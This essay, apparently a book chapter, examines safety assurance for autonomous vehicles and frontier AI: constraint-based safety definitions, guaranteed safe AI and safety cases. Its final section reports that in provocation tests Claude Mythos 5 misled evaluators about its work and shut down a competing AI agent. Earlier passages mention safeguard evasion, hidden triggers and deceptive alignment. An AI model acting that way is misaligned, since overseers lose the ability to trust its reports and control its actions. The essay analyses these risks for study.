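Under UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, developers accept that much may still be uncertain when a car goes into service. They have to track safety indicators and use problems found on the road to improve the design. ISO 21448 also provides for improvement after release, but Koopman and Widen object that it still assumes developers can reduce the risk to a reasonable level before the first car is sold. They doubt this is possible if most surprises are individually very rare, as in Koopman's heavy-tailed example.

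### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen think the definition of safety needs to change. Besides avoiding crashes, a human driver copes with things no designer listed, decides when the weather is too bad to drive, makes room for others and obeys the law. A driverless car has to do all of this itself. The table compares some definitions in current car standards with those Koopman and Widen propose.

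| Term | Current standards | Koopman and Widen's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable safety | No unreasonable risk (ISO 26262) | The system meets all its safety constraints, as a safety case shows |
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm (ISO 26262) | Probability of a loss, or a pattern of losses, and its importance to the people affected |
| Harm or loss | Injury to people (ISO 26262) | Also damage to property, animals, the environment or society |
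| Scope of a safety case | A given use in a given environment (UL 4600) | No limit to a given environment |

A safety constraint is any limit that the people affected place on risk or on other aspects of the system. Low overall risk is one such constraint, but achieving it can't make up for breaking another. Koopman and Widen removed the "given environment" because a driverless car has to notice by itself that it has left the conditions it was designed for, and respond acceptably.

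Their main example is a fleet that halves total road deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, gives figures of about 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States and about 7,500 pedestrian deaths. With those numbers, the example looks like this:

| Deaths per year | Now | With the new fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7,500 | 15,000 |
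| Everyone else | 32,500 | 5,000 |
| Total | 40,000 | 20,000 |

A developer who minimises total deaths would choose this fleet, because it prevents 27,500 deaths among other road users and causes 7,500 more among pedestrians. Even if the developer gives pedestrian deaths extra weight, the fleet still scores as an improvement unless each one counts as more than about 3.7 other deaths. Whatever the weight, a large enough benefit to passengers can outweigh any number of pedestrian deaths. Koopman objects that a single weighted score lets one group's safety concerns override another's. A rule that pedestrian deaths must not rise prevents this.

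He calls the alternative satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. A design must reach an acceptable level on every constraint, and improvement beyond that is optional. His constraints include being no worse than human drivers overall, not shifting substantial risk onto an identifiable group, driving defensively, obeying the rules of the road unless there is good reason not to, and not drawing passengers away from safer public transport.

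This resembles a constrained Markov decision process applied to a whole society, and it has a similar drawback. If the fleet in the table were the only one available, the constraint on pedestrian deaths would keep it off the road, and 20,000 more people would die each year than if it were deployed. Koopman accepts that a fleet that meets all the constraints may save fewer lives at first, and expects developers to improve it later. Whether the delay is justified depends on how wrong it is to make some people safer by endangering others, which can't be determined from accident statistics.

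Many constraints also create a statistical problem. A regulator might test whether a fleet is as safe as human drivers for each of 20 groups. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers for every group will fail at least one test about 64% of the time. The regulator has to allow for this, or it will ban acceptable fleets.

Constraints on outcomes, like counts of crashes, cover harm even from faults that no engineer has thought of, but they can't prevent the first disaster of a new kind.

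### Who decides what is acceptable

Somebody has to set Koopman's thresholds and decide what Bragg and Habli's phrase "acceptably safe" means. Bragg and Habli discuss the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that a robot's only objective should be to maximise the realisation of human values. They ask whose values those would be, since people disagree about how to trade safety against privacy and liberty.

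Even for driverless cars alone, proposals for how safe a system must be before it is deployed differ widely. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites a study in which people might tolerate driverless cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but broad acceptance would require cars a hundred times as safe. It also cites a RAND report that popularised the idea of deploying the cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would meet the 10% threshold but neither of the other two.

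In practice, the organisation responsible for a system often decides how much risk to tolerate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety engineers call this organisation the risk owner. In Britain, the risk owner has to reduce a risk until the effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues say that regulators and users should help decide how much risk to tolerate, but they don't mention bystanders, such as pedestrians who have never used a robotaxi but could be hit by one.

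A 2020 report for the European Commission gives bystanders more protection by recommending that no category of road user face a higher risk, even if total harm falls. The location of harm matters too. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the San Francisco fire department's 74 incidents happened near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The district's unusually high number of emergency calls may explain much of the concentration, but residents were exposed to the extra risk either way.

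### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues take the opposite view to Bragg and Habli about what engineers can specify in advance. The group includes Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, who proved the limits on Markovian rewards described earlier. They want AI systems to carry a quantitative safety guarantee with three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
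- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The specification can be richer than a reward and can include, for example, rules about what would have happened if the system had acted differently. It must also be possible to satisfy completely, so that there is no pressure to optimise further.

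Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case with the weakness of testing. OpenAI had people evaluate ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone can also plant a trigger in a model and make the trigger cryptographically hard to detect. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers developed a deeper theory. The comparison supports their case for theory, but engineers also learned from the collapses, and nobody wants to learn about powerful AI from similar failures.

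World models vary greatly in quality. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proven consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. Because human behaviour is hard to predict, the model can list everything people might do without assigning probabilities, and the verifier then checks every possibility. The shield for the hot-water tank treats the flow of water in the same way.

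As with a shield, the guarantee is only as complete as the model. If the floor plan leaves out a fire door, even a correct proof that the delivery robot never blocks an escape route does not cover that door.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and the system provably meets its specification according to the model, then over $n$ steps

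$$\Pr(\text{specification met})\ge(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With one step per second and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, the robot's guarantee weakens quickly:

| Period of operation | Steps | Guaranteed probability of meeting the specification |
|---|---|---|
| One lobby trip | 40 | 99.996% |
| One eight-hour day | 28,800 | 97.2% |
| 250 working days | 7.2 million | 0.07% |

The robot would probably do much better over the year than the guaranteed 0.07%, because an error in the model often does no harm, but a guarantee that low is worthless. To guarantee 99%, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about 1.4 in a billion. The proof does not supply $\varepsilon$, so engineers have to estimate it from experience, which is as hard as estimating the rate of unknown hazards.

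Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. This helps if each check finds and corrects errors in the model. If the floor plan omits a fire door, for example, the omission will remain at the next check unless someone inspects the building.

Their second reply, about extreme dangers, is that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan to take control from humans would itself need an accurate understanding of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This is reasonable for deliberate plans, but a machine can cause an accident without understanding anything, as the robot does when it blocks the door. People may also be unable to read an accurate model inside an AI, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability and accuracy can conflict.

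Their last and best reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator can challenge a written assumption, and a fire officer who reads the floor plan may notice the missing door. But not every approach depends on the same assumptions. Waymo's injury counts include crashes whose causes no engineer had modelled, so they can reveal dangers that a proof would miss. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong, with a backup system ready to take over.

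Formal verification looks most practical where the specification is short. Its proponents' examples include a computer that provably can't be logged into without the right credentials and a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would first have to define harm precisely and model what people do with the advice. Proponents expect AI to do much of the work of writing proofs, which would make verification easier, but defining harm would be just as hard.

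### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

The same dispute has reached frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues argue that much of the research behind such cases departs from established practice. They say researchers concentrate on the decision to release a model and infer that it is safe because testers didn't find dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, rely on decisions made throughout development to reduce the chance of a crash, and treat a successful test flight as only part of the evidence.

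One proposal is for a safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. To reduce the risk that a model helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon, developers could first filter the training data, then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then add further safeguards. At each stage they would record the remaining risk and who accepted it. Good records would show outsiders where a developer had accepted a risk, but not that the final model was safe, because careful people can still overlook a hazard.

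Their sample safety case covers weapons assistance and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. It is a template, with "X%" in place of many of the results. It also requires confidence that the list of hazardous behaviours is complete, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet settled which hazards belong on it. They doubt that formal proofs can work for large general-purpose networks, so they would probably not expect Dalrymple and colleagues' approach to supply what is missing.

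Other researchers are trying to adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI. This method, used for nuclear power stations, combines fault trees with probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that it assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance. That assumption is a poor fit for a model that can attempt almost any task and make its errors look convincing. The European Union's code of practice for such models requires "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no consensus on what that is.

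Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues propose one method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). As Jackson and colleagues describe it, analysts examine a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace how each could lead to harm, then work backwards from possible harms to the features that would enable them. They then estimate a range of risk for each category and record their assumptions. Working in both directions should reveal more hazards than a list of familiar scenarios, much as guide words do in HAZOP. Jackson and colleagues call the approach robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is one of them, so their assessment is not independent.

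### The evidence in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published detailed assessments of the risk from its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions, meaning actions that go against what people intend, contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The company published an internal review and an independent one by METR alongside the report.

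In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, an article in the Japanese trade publication ITmedia. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, its Claude Mythos 5 model misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a competing AI agent. The conditions were extreme, so the tests don't show how often the model would do such things in ordinary use. In changing the rating, Anthropic revised its safety argument in response to new evidence, as a dynamic safety case requires.

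Outside review can also change the argument. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February report. The second accounted for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

METR examined the later claim about misalignment in October 2026, in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but it based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

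These two judgements are compatible because a catastrophe of this kind requires a model that is both misaligned and capable enough to succeed. In a hypothetical example, if a model has a 50% chance of being misaligned and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe if it is, the risk is 1 in 2,000. If a later model's chance of succeeding were 1 in 10, the risk would be 1 in 20, even if the evidence about its alignment were no worse. An assessment that relies on limited capabilities therefore has to be repeated as models improve, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.
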